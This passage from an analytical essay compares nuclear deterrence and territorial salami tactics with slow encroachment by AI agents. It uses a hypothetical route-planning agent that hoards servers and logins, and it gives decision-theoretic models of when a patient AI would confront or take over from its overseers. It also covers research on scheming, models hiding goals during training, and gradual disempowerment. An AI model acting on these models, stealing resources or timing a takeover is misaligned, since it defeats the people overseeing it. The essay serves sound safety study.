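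Bell and Miller found that the apparent increase in small conflicts between nuclear-armed states disappeared once they accounted for how often each pair had fought before both had nuclear weapons. Hostile neighbours have more reason to want such weapons, so anyone who simply compares pairs with and without them will attribute existing hostility to the weapons.

Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, argue that both studies used the wrong comparison, because most pairs of states, such as Tanzania and Turkey, have nothing to fight about. The nuclear pairs are also a poor sample, because 25 of the 44 in their data had no military disputes, while India and Pakistan account for 2 per cent of the observations but about a quarter of the total conflict score.

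They therefore studied three rivalries separately with a method called synthetic control. For India and Pakistan, they built an imaginary non-nuclear pair from a weighted average of other rivals, mainly Egypt and Israel (56.5 per cent) and Greece and Turkey (32.4 per cent). They chose the weights so that the imaginary pair matched the conflict between India and Pakistan before 1990, when they start counting Pakistan as a nuclear power. After 1990, conflict between India and Pakistan rose sharply but hardly changed in the imaginary pair.

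This fits the paradox, but the other two rivalries do not. Conflict between China and India stayed close to the predicted level after India acquired nuclear weapons. Conflict between North Korea and the United States was lower than predicted, although Bailo and Goldsmith count North Korea as a nuclear power from 2006 and had only four years of data after that. Their data end in 2010, so they miss the 2020 clash in the Himalayas that killed at least twenty Indian soldiers. Even the result for India and Pakistan depends partly on the scoring, which treats all wars with more than 1,000 deaths alike, so Kargil counts as much as the much bloodier war of 1971.

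These tests all measure whether states have nuclear weapons, not how secure those weapons are from a first strike, which was Snyder's subject. Kroenig and Trager built a dataset of nuclear stability to address this limitation. In their formal model, an incentive for either side to strike first makes conventional war much less likely.

States may also fight through others. Atwell and Logan (2026) argue in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* that earlier results were mixed because researchers overlooked this indirect conflict. After adding a measure of it, Atwell and Logan found that pairs of nuclear powers were significantly more likely to fight indirectly. A company could make the same mistake if it counted its own agents' trespasses but not those of the sub-agents they launch.

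The evidence that nuclear deterrence causes more direct small conflicts is therefore weak, but this helps the optimist less than it might seem. The alarming reading requires only that trespasses continue despite the threat of shutdown, not that the threat causes them, and Bell and Miller found no significant drop in low-level conflict between nuclear powers. *Nuclear Weapons as Shields* (Beardsley and Asal 2009), a study of every international crisis from 1945 to 2000, found that the opponents of nuclear states held back from violence, but that nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred.

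### How states take territory

The political scientist Dan Altman has collected data on how states have gained territory since 1918. *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (Altman 2018) describes three methods. A state can try to conquer its neighbour outright, as Iraq did with Kuwait in 1990. It can threaten its neighbour until the neighbour gives up the land, as Germany did to get the Sudetenland in 1938. Or it can seize a small area and bet that the owner will not fight to recover it. According to figures that Maass cites in *Salami Tactics*, these small seizures have produced about nine territorial gains since the First World War for every one produced by a threat.

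Colas (2022), in *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis*, uses Altman's research, which counts 65 faits accomplis since 1945 and only four attempts to absorb a whole state. Colas says faits accomplis frequently lead to armed conflict, but seizures of islands rarely lead to war. Of the 36 island seizures Altman counts since 1918, only Argentina's seizure of the Falklands in 1982 led to war, and no third country fired a shot to defend the victim in any of them. Many disputed islands are nearly empty, so these cases may be a poor guide to what happens when a state takes a town. Altman thinks a miscalculated fait accompli is probably the most likely way for the United States to end up at war with Russia or China.

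Most faits accomplis since 1990 took place where there was no garrison. Colas writes that this may be because troops deter seizures, or because states station troops only on land they value and would fight for anyway. He adds that a vigorous military response during a seizure is often enough to defeat it. Both findings fit the case for stopping a trespass early instead of punishing it afterwards.

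These counts leave out every seizure that a state considered but decided against, so they cannot measure how often deterrence works. A company's log of stolen logins has the same gap. The counts also treat each seizure as a separate event, so finding out how often one led to another requires following particular cases.

### What happened after the first gain

| Case | Early gain | What followed | Reading it favours |
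|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish Florida | Baton Rouge, 1810 | The United States took the rest of Florida, then everything from Texas to California | Alarming |
| Kargil | Mountain posts in Kashmir, 1999 | India retook many of them and Pakistan withdrew | Reassuring |
| South China Sea | Mischief Reef, 1995 | China built artificial islands and military bases | Mostly alarming |
| Crimea | The whole peninsula, 2014 | Russia backed a war in eastern Ukraine, then launched a full-scale invasion in 2022 | Alarming, with some comfort in the response |

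American seizures of Spanish territory in Florida show that salami tactics do not depend on nuclear weapons. In 1810 President James Madison sent an agent to encourage a revolt in Spanish West Florida. Rebels seized the fort at Baton Rouge that September, and Madison annexed the surrounding district a month later. In 1812 a band of Georgians calling themselves "Patriots" took Amelia Island, on the Atlantic coast. Madison disowned them when Britain protested, but told the governor of Georgia not to make them hand anything back to Spain. American forces took Mobile in 1813 without a fight, and in 1818 General Andrew Jackson captured every remaining Spanish fort except St Augustine.

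John Quincy Adams, the secretary of state, then warned Spain's negotiator that without an early agreement, "Spain would not have the possession of Florida to give us". Spain ceded Florida in 1819 in return for a fixed border that left Texas to Spain. Six years later Adams, by then president, told his envoy in Mexico to ask about moving that border further west.

The case only partly supports the alarming reading. Jackson's capture of the forts made Spain's losses harder to reverse, as that reading predicts. But the earlier gains were mostly a result of Spain's decline, and there is little sign that they caused it. Much of Spain's weakness had nothing to do with Florida, since it had been through a civil war at home and rebels were breaking up its empire in South America. An AI's small gains could likewise come while people were losing control for some other reason, and taking back those gains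 would not then restore control.

At Kargil, the defender recovered the territory it had lost. In early 1999, Pakistani troops, whom Pakistan described as local militants, occupied mountain positions on India's side of the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. India attacked with infantry, artillery and aircraft but did not send its forces across the line. Pakistan agreed to withdraw in July, under American pressure and as India was retaking the heights.

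Scholars disagree about why India limited its response. Some cite the Indian army chief, who said the government wanted international support, while others believe India feared Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Bailo and Goldsmith think the available evidence cannot settle the question. India found a response between accepting the loss and risking a nuclear war, and it worked. However, more than a thousand people died, and the two countries have fought over Kashmir since, including for four days in May 2025.

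China's gains in the South China Sea have lasted. In 1995 the Philippines discovered that China had put up buildings on Mischief Reef. China said they were shelters for fishermen. From 2013 China dredged sand onto that reef and others to make artificial islands, and built military runways on three of them. In January 2017 Rex Tillerson, the nominee for US secretary of state, told the Senate that the island-building had to stop and that China should not have access to the islands. No one enforced either demand, and China still uses the islands.

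Altman asks whether a fait accompli would be a better response to such moves than threats. Vietnam has since enlarged reefs of its own. That limits what China can take next, but China keeps everything it has already built. An optimist could add that three decades of these gains have not led to a major war or given China undisputed control of the South China Sea.

Russia seized Crimea in 2014 with soldiers in unmarked uniforms, who took over the parliament, the airports and the military bases. Colas puts Ukraine's losses at 10,000 square miles, two million citizens and most of its navy, with only one Ukrainian casualty. President Obama ruled out a military response, and the United States and the European Union imposed sanctions instead. Russia's prime minister estimated that these had cost the country more than $100 billion by the end of 2015, but Russia kept Crimea and supported separatists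 fighting in eastern Ukraine. Maass argues that Vladimir Putin probably expected sanctions and went ahead because nobody was likely to reverse the annexation. Penalties may therefore fail to deter an aggressor that expects to keep what it takes.

In February 2022 Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine, sending some of its forces north from Crimea. Taking Crimea had therefore not satisfied Russia, and it had given Russia a better starting position for the larger attack. But the invasion was an open attempt to take the capital rather than another limited encroachment, and it provoked much heavier sanctions and large deliveries of weapons to Ukraine. Ukraine had also spent eight years rebuilding its army, and Russia failed to take Kyiv. If an AI's small encroachments worried people enough to make similar preparations, a later bid for takeover might fail for the same reason. Many people could still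 be harmed, as they were in Mariupol, but the optimist claims only that people would keep control in the end.

These cases are not a random sample. Maass chose his examples of American and Russian expansion because they fitted the conditions of his model, and Bailo and Goldsmith suspect that scholars write so much about India and Pakistan because the rivalry seems to confirm the paradox. Seizures that led to nothing further attract less attention. An optimist could point instead to West Berlin, where small Western garrisons surrounded by Soviet-controlled territory held out throughout the Cold War. The four cases show that small gains can lead to large ones and that a limited response can reverse them, but not how often either happens.

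### How AI systems differ from states

India had to fight uphill against an army to recover its territory, but the shipping company owns the machines its route-planning agent runs on and can reset the agent's allowance with a command. This favours the reassuring reading, because a response is much easier and more likely to work than any available to Spain or Ukraine. The advantage lasts only while the agent stays on machines the company controls. Trespasses on a computer network can also be harder to notice. Ukraine knew at once that it had lost Crimea, whereas the company may not notice the loss of thirty processor hours for months.

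An AI's abilities can change within months, when its developer trains a new version or gives it better tools, while the balance of power between states usually shifts more slowly. This difference mostly favours the alarming reading, because overseers may have tested their safeguards against a much weaker system. The threat of shutdown could then stop working even if the AI had taken nothing, and a limit on cumulative trespasses would give no warning.

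But developers have some control over these jumps, because they decide when to release a new version and can test it before giving it access to anything important. A state cannot inspect a rival's new army and delay its deployment until it passes. How much this control helps depends on whether the developer is willing to delay a release and whether the AI behaves the same way afterwards as it does in tests.

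People can also copy and retrain AI systems, which supports both readings. India could defeat Pakistan's troops but not change Pakistan's goals, whereas a developer can try to change an AI's goals, although retraining may only teach it to hide them. Historians can study only one Kargil conflict, but a developer could put ten thousand copies of an agent in the same staged situation and vary only the chance of shutdown. That should give overseers better evidence about deterrence than 805 observations of nuclear powers.

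However, copies share faults. If one copy of the route planner has learned to keep spare servers, the others have probably learned it too, so a minor problem at one company may also be happening at a thousand others. Shutting down one copy also leaves the rest running. If the copies have the same goals, each may value another's gains almost as much as its own, which states rarely do even with close allies.

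The most important difference for the paradox is that the company can switch off the route planner without risking its own destruction, so the vulnerability is not mutual. For now, this strongly favours the reassuring reading. In Kroenig and Trager's terms, the situation is unstable because one side can safely strike first, and their model predicts fewer limited attacks in that case.

A better comparison may therefore be with pairs of states where only one has nuclear weapons. Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict in these pairs, though not more war, apparently because nuclear states widen their interests and get into disputes with new opponents. Humans hold the weapon in the AI case, so that result is no reason to expect more trespasses by AI. Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, reanalysed their data and found the increase in low-level conflict less robust than they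 had claimed. He also found robust evidence that other states are less likely to target nuclear powers in military disputes. If that carries over to AI, the threat of shutdown may discourage some small trespasses as well as takeover attempts.

It would apply less well once the company depended on its agent. If shutting the agent down for a week would bankrupt the company, the two would be much more like a pair of nuclear powers, even if the agent had never threatened anyone. Like Eisenhower, the company's managers would have a threat that nobody expected them to carry out over a minor offence.

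## Would AI systems be patient enough to advance by small steps?

The shipping company might take years to become so dependent on its route planner that it could not survive a week without it. An agent would deliberately work towards that dependence only if it had a goal that lay further in the future. The alarming reading of limited encroachment assumes that some misaligned AIs would have such long-term goals and would avoid doing anything rash in the meantime.

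Such an agent would need a long concern horizon, meaning that it cares about distant results. It would also have to keep track of a long plan while carrying it out, and be willing to pass up a tempting chance today because a better one may come. An agent can have some of these traits without the others. Suppose the route planner cares how good the company's routes will be in ten years and can keep a plan going for months. If it learns on Monday that the company will replace it on Friday, it still has little reason to wait until next month.

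### How long do an AI's concerns last?

In the 2025 essay that compares an AI's rogue and honest options, Carlsmith lists a long enough time horizon as one condition for going rogue. The AI must care about consequences far enough ahead that it has time to gain power and use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might do better with stolen computing power, but its time could run out before the theft helped. The faster an AI can gain and use power, the less patience it needs, but Carlsmith expects that seeking large amounts of power would usually require a fair amount of patience.

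He sees no strong commercial case for AIs that plan over unlimited time. He thinks many of the tasks people want done are too short to make large-scale power-seeking worthwhile, even for a very capable agent. His exceptions include helping a company grow over five years and managing a retirement portfolio. Route planning could be a short or long task. An agent trying to get today's ships in on time has little use for power next year, but one trying to halve the fleet's fuel bill by 2031 has a reason to care who controls it in 2030.

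An AI might also come to care about results further in the future than its developers intended. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines a training "episode" as the period over which training directly pushes a model to care about the results of its actions. If training runs from January to July, an episode can't last more than six months, because nothing after July can affect the training. But a model rewarded for collecting gold coins within ten minutes might learn to want as many coins as possible in those ten minutes, or as many as possible ever, and both goals could earn about the same reward.

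One reason to expect a longer-term goal is that goals don't naturally come with a time limit. A model that has learned to solve the maths problem in front of it may still have the goal of getting it solved after its five minutes are up. It may also measure time in steps or words instead of hours, so even a time limit it did learn might not correspond to a fixed number of hours.

However, training gives a model no direct reason to care about later results, and it penalises the model for sacrificing present reward to get them. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that has five minutes to solve a problem and spends them writing an impassioned letter asking the world to solve it sometime in the next century. Developers can test for long-term goals by, for example, offering a model that wants coins more of them later in exchange for fewer now, and they can train it to refuse. This works best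 before the model understands that it is in training. After that, a model with a long-term goal of getting coins might refuse the offer to hide that goal.

Carlsmith thinks training on longer tasks makes long-lasting goals somewhat more likely. He is also concerned about attempts to teach long-term goals through short tasks. A developer that wants a model to maximise profit over a year can't wait a year for each result, so it may reward actions that look likely to raise profit. If this works, the model will care about results well beyond the training episode, and the developer may not be able to tell exactly which results it cares about. Safety training can have a similar effect, because developers want a model to refuse to help build a bomb even if nobody will set it off for ten years.

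Training an AI on short tasks doesn't guarantee that it will care only about the short term, either. Carlsmith describes an experiment by Krueger and colleagues (2020) in which an agent could either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. Agents trained with one common method learned to take the point. Those trained with another, Q-learning, sometimes learned to give the points away almost 90 per cent of the time, although the method's settings gave no weight to rewards on later days. These were tiny agents in an artificial game, but an optimist who expects AIs to be short-sighted because their training tasks are short would still need to check how the training worked.

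In 2023 Carlsmith estimated a chance of about 25 per cent that a goal-directed model would perform well in training largely as a strategy for gaining power later. He assumed that the model was somewhat better than humans, understood its situation and had trained on varied, long, real-world tasks. He thought that shorter tasks might reduce the risk. The figure is one person's judgement, but it implies that concern for long-term outcomes is a real possibility but not the normal result of training.

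### When does a patient agent fight?

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* works out how patient an AI must be before it prefers to fight. In its model, an agent earns a reward of 1 at each step. If it cooperates, there is a fixed probability *p* at every step that people shut it down for good. It can instead confront them at the start, which always succeeds and removes the risk for ever. Confrontation costs the agent that step's reward and a further one-off amount *C*. With a discount factor of *δ*, cooperation is worth

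1 / (1 − *δ*(1 − *p*))

and confrontation is worth

*δ* / (1 − *δ*) − *C*

Suppose *p* is 1 per cent and *C* is zero. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 values confrontation at 99 and cooperation at 50.25, so it fights. With a discount factor of 0.9, the values are 9 and 9.17, so it cooperates. Agents switch from cooperating to fighting at a discount factor of about 0.91.

The result at 0.9 is so close that it depends on timing. If the agent could collect its usual reward during the step in which it fought, confrontation would be worth 10 and even the impatient agent would choose it. A more informative measure is how much each agent would give up to eliminate the risk, which is only 0.83 of one step's reward for the impatient agent and nearly 50 steps' worth for the patient one. Almost any substantial obstacle would therefore deter the impatient agent.

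The paper concludes that a capable AI with a long enough horizon will confront people unless strong alignment or institutions prevent it. But patience is dangerous in this model because people may shut the agent down even if it behaves perfectly, so the risk of shutdown doesn't deter it from confrontation. If people shut down only agents that misbehaved, cooperation would be worth 1/(1 − *δ*), which is 1 more than confrontation at every discount factor. The patient agent would then have no reason to fight, and it would have more to lose than the impatient one if it fought and failed.

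The assumption that confrontation always succeeds also matters. If failure meant shutdown, the agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would fight only if its chance of success were above 51 per cent, while an agent with a discount factor of 0.999 would fight if its chance were just over 9 per cent. If people may shut down an extremely patient agent whatever it does, it has reason to fight even when it is unlikely to win.

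### Adding the slow route

The model also leaves out small steps, because its agent must confront people either immediately or never. According to a footnote, the analysis would be more complex if waiting could improve the agent's odds or reduce its losses from a confrontation. Salami tactics are meant to achieve these effects.

The next table adds two kinds of encroachment, using invented figures. A cooperative agent still faces a 1 per cent risk of shutdown per step, and an encroaching one faces 2 per cent. In the first kind, the agent uses what it takes immediately and earns 1.1 per step instead of 1. In the second, it saves what it takes for twenty steps, earning the usual 1, and then attempts a takeover. Saving raises the takeover's chance of success from 30 to 90 per cent, and the agent is shut down if it fails.

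| Option | Worth at a discount factor of 0.9 | Worth at a discount factor of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 9.17 | 50.25 |
| Steal and use it at once | 9.32 | 36.9 |
| Attempt takeover now | 2.7 | 29.7 |
| Save for twenty steps, then attempt takeover | 8.4 | 63.9 |

The patient agent chooses the slow campaign, despite a one-in-three chance that people will shut it down before it is ready. An agent does better by campaigning than by cooperating only if its discount factor is above about 0.98. For an immediate and certain takeover, the threshold would be 0.91. So the alarming reading is right that a deliberate campaign requires patience.

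Petty theft does not require patience. An impatient agent steals because it gets the extra reward now and hardly cares about the future it puts at risk. A patient agent has much more to lose, so stealing for immediate use would leave it worse off. Maass's inequality also allows for impatient theft, because an immediate gain can justify a fait accompli even for an aggressor that expects nothing later.

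This partly supports the reassuring reading. If an AI steals because it is impatient, even a long record of thefts may not be leading to anything larger. But the alarming reading could still be right even if some of the AIs that steal have no plan. An impatient agent may leave behind copied logins and scheduled jobs, and a more patient system could find them later.

Overseers may be able to distinguish the two kinds of encroachment by checking how the agent uses what it takes. If it takes thirty processor hours every week and uses them to improve that week's routes, it seems to want quick results. A billing login that it renews every month but never uses is harder to explain that way, although the renewal could be a mistake.

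### Retirement as a reason for haste

Even an AI that cares about the distant future may not expect to be running then. Suppose the route planner faces a 10 per cent chance each month that the company will retire it, whatever it does. Its chance of still running after two years is 0.9^24, or about 8 per cent. If a gain two years away is useful to the agent only while it is running, the agent should give that gain a weight of about 0.08, even if it doesn't discount the future at all. Regular replacement therefore helps the optimist's case, because it gives a patient agent, like an impatient one, a reason not to start a slow campaign.

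However, a successful takeover would remove the risk of shutdown but leave the agent just as impatient. Suppose the agent with a discount factor of 0.99 faces a 10 per cent risk of shutdown per step when it cooperates, instead of 1 per cent. Cooperation is now worth 9.17, the same as for the impatient agent in the table. But a successful takeover is still worth 99, so an immediate attempt with a 30 per cent chance of success is worth 29.7. If the agent first saves for twenty steps at an 11 per cent risk of shutdown per step, the campaign is worth only 14.8, so it attempts a takeover at once.

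Seven out of ten such attempts would fail, probably visibly. Failed attempts would give overseers evidence they usually lack when deterrence works, and they might respond by limiting what other agents could do. An optimist could prefer this to a campaign that stays quiet until it has a 90 per cent chance of success. But three attempts in ten would succeed, so hasty AIs are reassuring only if people keep their chance of success very low. With these figures, the agent would cooperate if that chance were below about 9 per cent.

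### Would the next version want the same thing?

Retirement matters less to an AI whose goal doesn't require it to do the work itself. If the route planner's goal is for the company's ships to arrive on time, whichever system brings this about, a successor with the same goal is nearly as good as its own survival.

Suppose each replacement has an even chance of both sharing the goal and being able to use what its predecessor took. The chance that the campaign breaks down in a given month then falls from 10 per cent to 5, and a gain two years away has a weight of 0.29. If nine out of ten replacements carry on the campaign, the weight is 0.79. A replacement that shares the goal could still lose access to the gains, for example if the company deletes the notes where the old agent stored a login.

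Copies of a single AI version probably share goals, but a goal can refer to the agent that holds it. If ten copies of a route-planning AI each aim to maximize their own score, they are rivals for the same spare servers. If all ten aim to keep the whole fleet running on time, they have good reason to help one another.

It is harder to predict whether goals carry over from one generation of AIs to the next. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith discusses several ways an AI might benefit when other AIs gain power. The AIs might have similar values by default, they might coordinate despite different values, or an AI might want AIs in general to have more power. Similar values and coordination worry him most, although he finds several of these possibilities speculative or dependent on unusually specific goals.

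He also doubts that a model could reliably protect its own goals while developers went on training it. Training might keep changing those goals even if the model behaved perfectly to prevent it. The goals might also drift, because a model that behaves well only as a strategy will behave the same way whichever long-term goal it has. This favours the reassuring reading, since each round of training may interrupt a long campaign. But two generations might acquire the same fault independently, which would be alarming. If a developer's scoring method taught one version to hoard servers, it might teach the next version to do the same.

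### What models choose when the reward comes later

Researchers have started to measure time preferences in language models, usually by asking them to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. *EconEvals* (2025) compares sixteen models choosing, on a user's behalf, between $100 now and more money one month to five years later. Their choices implied annual interest rates of 3.8 to 11.4 per cent. GPT-5's rate was 4.9 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's was 11.3 per cent. Most models were fairly consistent, and in a test of six, adding the user's name to the question made little difference.

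A gain two years away keeps about 91 per cent of its value at a discount rate of 4.9 per cent a year, and about 80 per cent at 11.4 per cent. If these rates applied to an AI's own goals, the 10 per cent monthly risk of retirement would discourage a slow campaign far more than impatience would.

Other experiments also found patient choices, but not always sensible ones. *Artificial Finance* (2025) compares seven models with people in 53 countries and finds the models at the patient end. Several had discount factors above 1, meaning they valued money more the longer they had to wait for it. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds that most models' choices do not fit any consistent pattern of discounting.

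Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, estimated that the models they tested discounted the future three to eight times less steeply than people do. But step-by-step reasoning made a small Qwen model less patient and a larger one more patient. They also asked thirty models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. When the money had to arrive within one to five years, only the smaller sum would come in time, but the small Qwen model still picked the larger sum about half the time, mostly because of the order of the options. Only leading models, including Claude models, GPT-5.4 and o3, chose correctly at least 95 per cent of the time.

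An instruction can also change how patient a model appears. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) told twelve models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented, then asked them to choose between getting a few cents sooner or later. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, adjusted their choices as instructed. Some others always gave the same answer or answered almost at random, and GPT-4o sometimes became less patient when told to think of the future.

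These results are weak evidence about encroachment. A model that chooses well for a client may be applying what it knows about ordinary interest rates, which need not reveal what it wants for itself. The models also gave up nothing by waiting, because they never received the money. A more relevant test would let an agent give up part of its score on the current task to gain access it could use only in a later one. Researchers could then vary the delay and the chance that a different model would do the later task.

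Measuring patience could eventually help developers control it. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found parts of the small Qwen model that were involved in its time preferences. By altering activity in those parts, they made long-term choices about 3.4 times more likely relative to short-term ones, and they could also shift the model towards short-term choices. Stronger changes made its writing worse, and the method may not work on a large model that is hiding its goals.

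### How long a plan can AI systems carry out?

The task horizon, which measures ability, has grown quickly. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimated in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that GPT-5 could succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 214 minutes. METR later corrected its method, lowering its figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May 2026, its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a task horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

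Sixteen hours of expert work is much less than a two-year campaign, and the figure doesn't measure what a model wants at the end of the sixteen hours. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) warns against confusing task horizon with memory, because a system can handle a great deal of text at once and still start every session with no memory of earlier ones. According to *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), current agents still work in separate runs, and the person who asked for the work decides when the next run begins. When an agent shortens its notes to make room for new ones, it can lose earlier instructions without warning, and it tends to drift from its goal as a task goes on.

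Some long tasks remain difficult for AI systems. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), agents run a simulated business and try to finish with as much cash as possible. Even in a shortened run of 50 simulated days, no model tested finished with more money than it had at the start. An AI that can't make a profit in a simulated market over 50 days would probably struggle to manipulate a real company for years. This supports the reassuring reading for now, but task horizons have been growing too fast for anyone to count on it for long.

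Slow encroachment may also be much easier to carry out than a long project. Keeping thirty spare processor hours takes a few minutes, and the agent doesn't have to remember last week's theft to steal again. If every run of the route planner has the same tendency to keep what it borrows, the company can lose as much as it would to a planned campaign. The agent needs a long plan only if it must take things in a particular order, conceal them from its overseers or choose when to use them.

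### The overseers' patience

An AI's patience also has to be compared with that of the people who might stop it. In *Over the Horizon* (2017), the political scientist David Edelstein examines the choice that Powell modelled, between confronting a rising state early and waiting until its aims are clearer. He argues that leaders focused on the short term tend to put off the problem and cooperate with the rising state for immediate benefits, which may help it grow.

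The shipping company's managers could do the same. In the earlier example, the company feared further losses of 40 and was willing to pay 12 for a shutdown with a 90 per cent chance of preventing them and recovering the 4 already taken. Suppose the manager deciding on the shutdown has a 10 per cent chance each month of moving to another job, and cares only about losses that occur before then. If the further losses are two years away, the manager counts them as 3.2 instead of 40. A shutdown seems to save only about 6.5, less than its cost of 12, so the manager lets the agent continue. If the losses were only one year away, a shutdown would seem to save about 13.8, and the manager would order it.

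The agent is the same in these cases. It may not be especially patient, since an agent that looks six months ahead could outlast managers who look only to the end of the quarter. The alarming reading can therefore be right even if AIs are less patient than it first appears to require. The company can reduce this problem by giving the decision to someone who will be accountable for the later losses, or by having software enforce a cumulative limit. Such a limit would still apply after the manager left, unless a successor with the same short horizon raised it.

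## Can people lose control step by step without any AI planning it?

The shipping company could lose the practical ability to switch off its route planner if it laid off its human planners, even if the agent never took a spare server. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that something similar could happen to whole societies, with people permanently losing their influence even though no AI had attempted a takeover or wanted one.

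### Why institutions have needed people

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways in which people keep large institutions working roughly in their interest. One is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other is that economies, states and cultures have always needed people to run them, and so could not neglect people entirely. They suspect this need matters more than deliberate action and is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

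Businesses need workers, and the wages they pay give people money to spend. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, so businesses mostly make things that people want. About 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour, a share that has hardly changed in over a century. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved on to others. A calculator could do the arithmetic, but someone still had to decide what to calculate. An AI that could do both, along with nearly all other mental work, would leave workers few other jobs to move to. They would lose their wages and, without redistribution on an unprecedented scale, most of their say in what the economy produces.

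People could lose control step by step even if no employer wants that to happen. A firm whose managers review every decision may lose customers to a firm whose AI decides faster. Employers pay social security contributions and meet safety standards for human staff, but face few comparable requirements for AI. Students have less reason to spend years learning a skill that software may soon replace, and the resulting shortage of skilled people gives employers more reason to use the software.

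People might not notice that they were losing control while they were getting richer. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people live well on investments or state payments but make a shrinking share of economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise as automation spreads and then collapse before it is complete. Rising wages would therefore be poor evidence that workers' position was secure.

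Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. States that get most of their revenue from oil depend less on their citizens and tend to be less answerable to them, and the same could happen to a government that mainly taxed AI profits. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders, and officers can refuse. If AI systems did the surveillance and policing, that restraint would disappear and protests would become easier to prevent.

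Culture is harder to measure. Ideas used to spread only through people, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to die out with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and repeat ideas, so an idea could spread without benefiting anybody. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted its outbursts, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, but it shows how a pattern of behaviour can spread partly because AI systems reproduce it easily.

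Institutions can be responsive to people they don't need economically. Politicians in democracies compete for the votes of retired people, who supply little labour. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and human officials count the votes. Nobody knows how well elections would protect a population if hardly any of its members were economically useful.

### When one institution corrects another

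If the economy stopped serving people, voters could ask the government to step in, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies can also influence government and voters. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape laws and public attitudes, and companies that profit from replacing workers could do the same. As those profits grew, the companies could spend more on keeping the law favourable.

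A successful correction can also leave people dependent on something else. Suppose automation destroys most jobs, and the government taxes AI profits to pay everyone an income. People can buy food again, but they now depend on payments from a government that no longer depends on their taxes. Their economic security lasts only as long as that government stays responsive to them. Regulating manipulative AI content has a similar drawback, because it gives officials more control over what citizens read and hear.

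This is why Kulveit and colleagues think it isn't enough to align each AI system with its designers' intentions. Every system could do exactly what its owner asked while people as a group lost influence. They propose countermeasures such as taxes on AI revenue and faster democratic procedures, but write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

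In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws a related distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. She defines a decisive risk as the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. An accumulative risk comes from a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares accumulative risk to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

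Her illustration is set in 2040. AI-generated fakes have made reasonable public debate nearly impossible, attackers use networks of insecure household devices against power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to manage. Then a shock that a healthier society would have absorbed causes the whole system to collapse.

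In this scenario people suffer many visible harms before a sudden break. In the milder version of gradual disempowerment, people may prosper and never face such a break, which would give them less reason to resist. Neither process resembles the sudden takeover that many discussions of AI risk assume. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh argues that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's philosophical model of how humanity might survive AI would have to become more complicated to account for accumulative risks.

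### Why there is nobody to threaten

Salami tactics and gradual disempowerment both proceed by small steps, and an observer might see the same result after ten years, but they differ in ways that matter for deterrence.

| | Salami tactics | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | An actor means to take more later | Nobody has to intend the overall result |
| Who gains | The actor that takes the slice | At first, those who adopt AI, and often their customers |
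| Consent | The owner did not agree | Someone with authority agreed to each step, but perhaps nobody agreed to the total |
| Whom to deter | The actor | No single actor |

Consent is less clear-cut than the table suggests, because the person who agrees to use an AI is often not the one who loses by it. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes simulations in which an AI assistant helps one person in the presence of a bystander. When the assistant could intervene directly and tried to infer its user's goal, the bystander lost power in 96 per cent of the generated settings. When it tried instead to increase its user's power to act, the bystander lost power in 27 per cent. These were small artificial worlds, but they show that an assistant can disempower someone without aiming to. In the shipping company, likewise, the managers agreed to let the route planner replace the human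 planners, who might have refused.

If a route planner is well-behaved, there is nothing for the threat of shutdown to prevent. Shutting it down would mainly hurt the company using it, and the same commercial pressures would soon lead the company to buy another.

A government could instead threaten the companies, for example with fines for dismissing their last human planners. That would also be deterrence, but it would have to work on thousands of firms that each gain from automating, especially while their competitors do. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value is lost to such rules, the harder companies will try to get around them. Countries that adopted strict rules might also lose power to countries that did not.

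An international agreement could reduce that pressure if each country could check that the others were complying. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, want arms control to address gradual disempowerment, among other dangers. They note that inspectors under a Cold War missile treaty could tell a banned missile from an identical-looking permitted one by measuring the neutrons each gave off. AI has no comparable test for detecting harmful outcomes in advance. Verifying that an officer has really thought about an AI's choice of target before approving it would be even harder.

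### A hospital that can no longer switch off its AI

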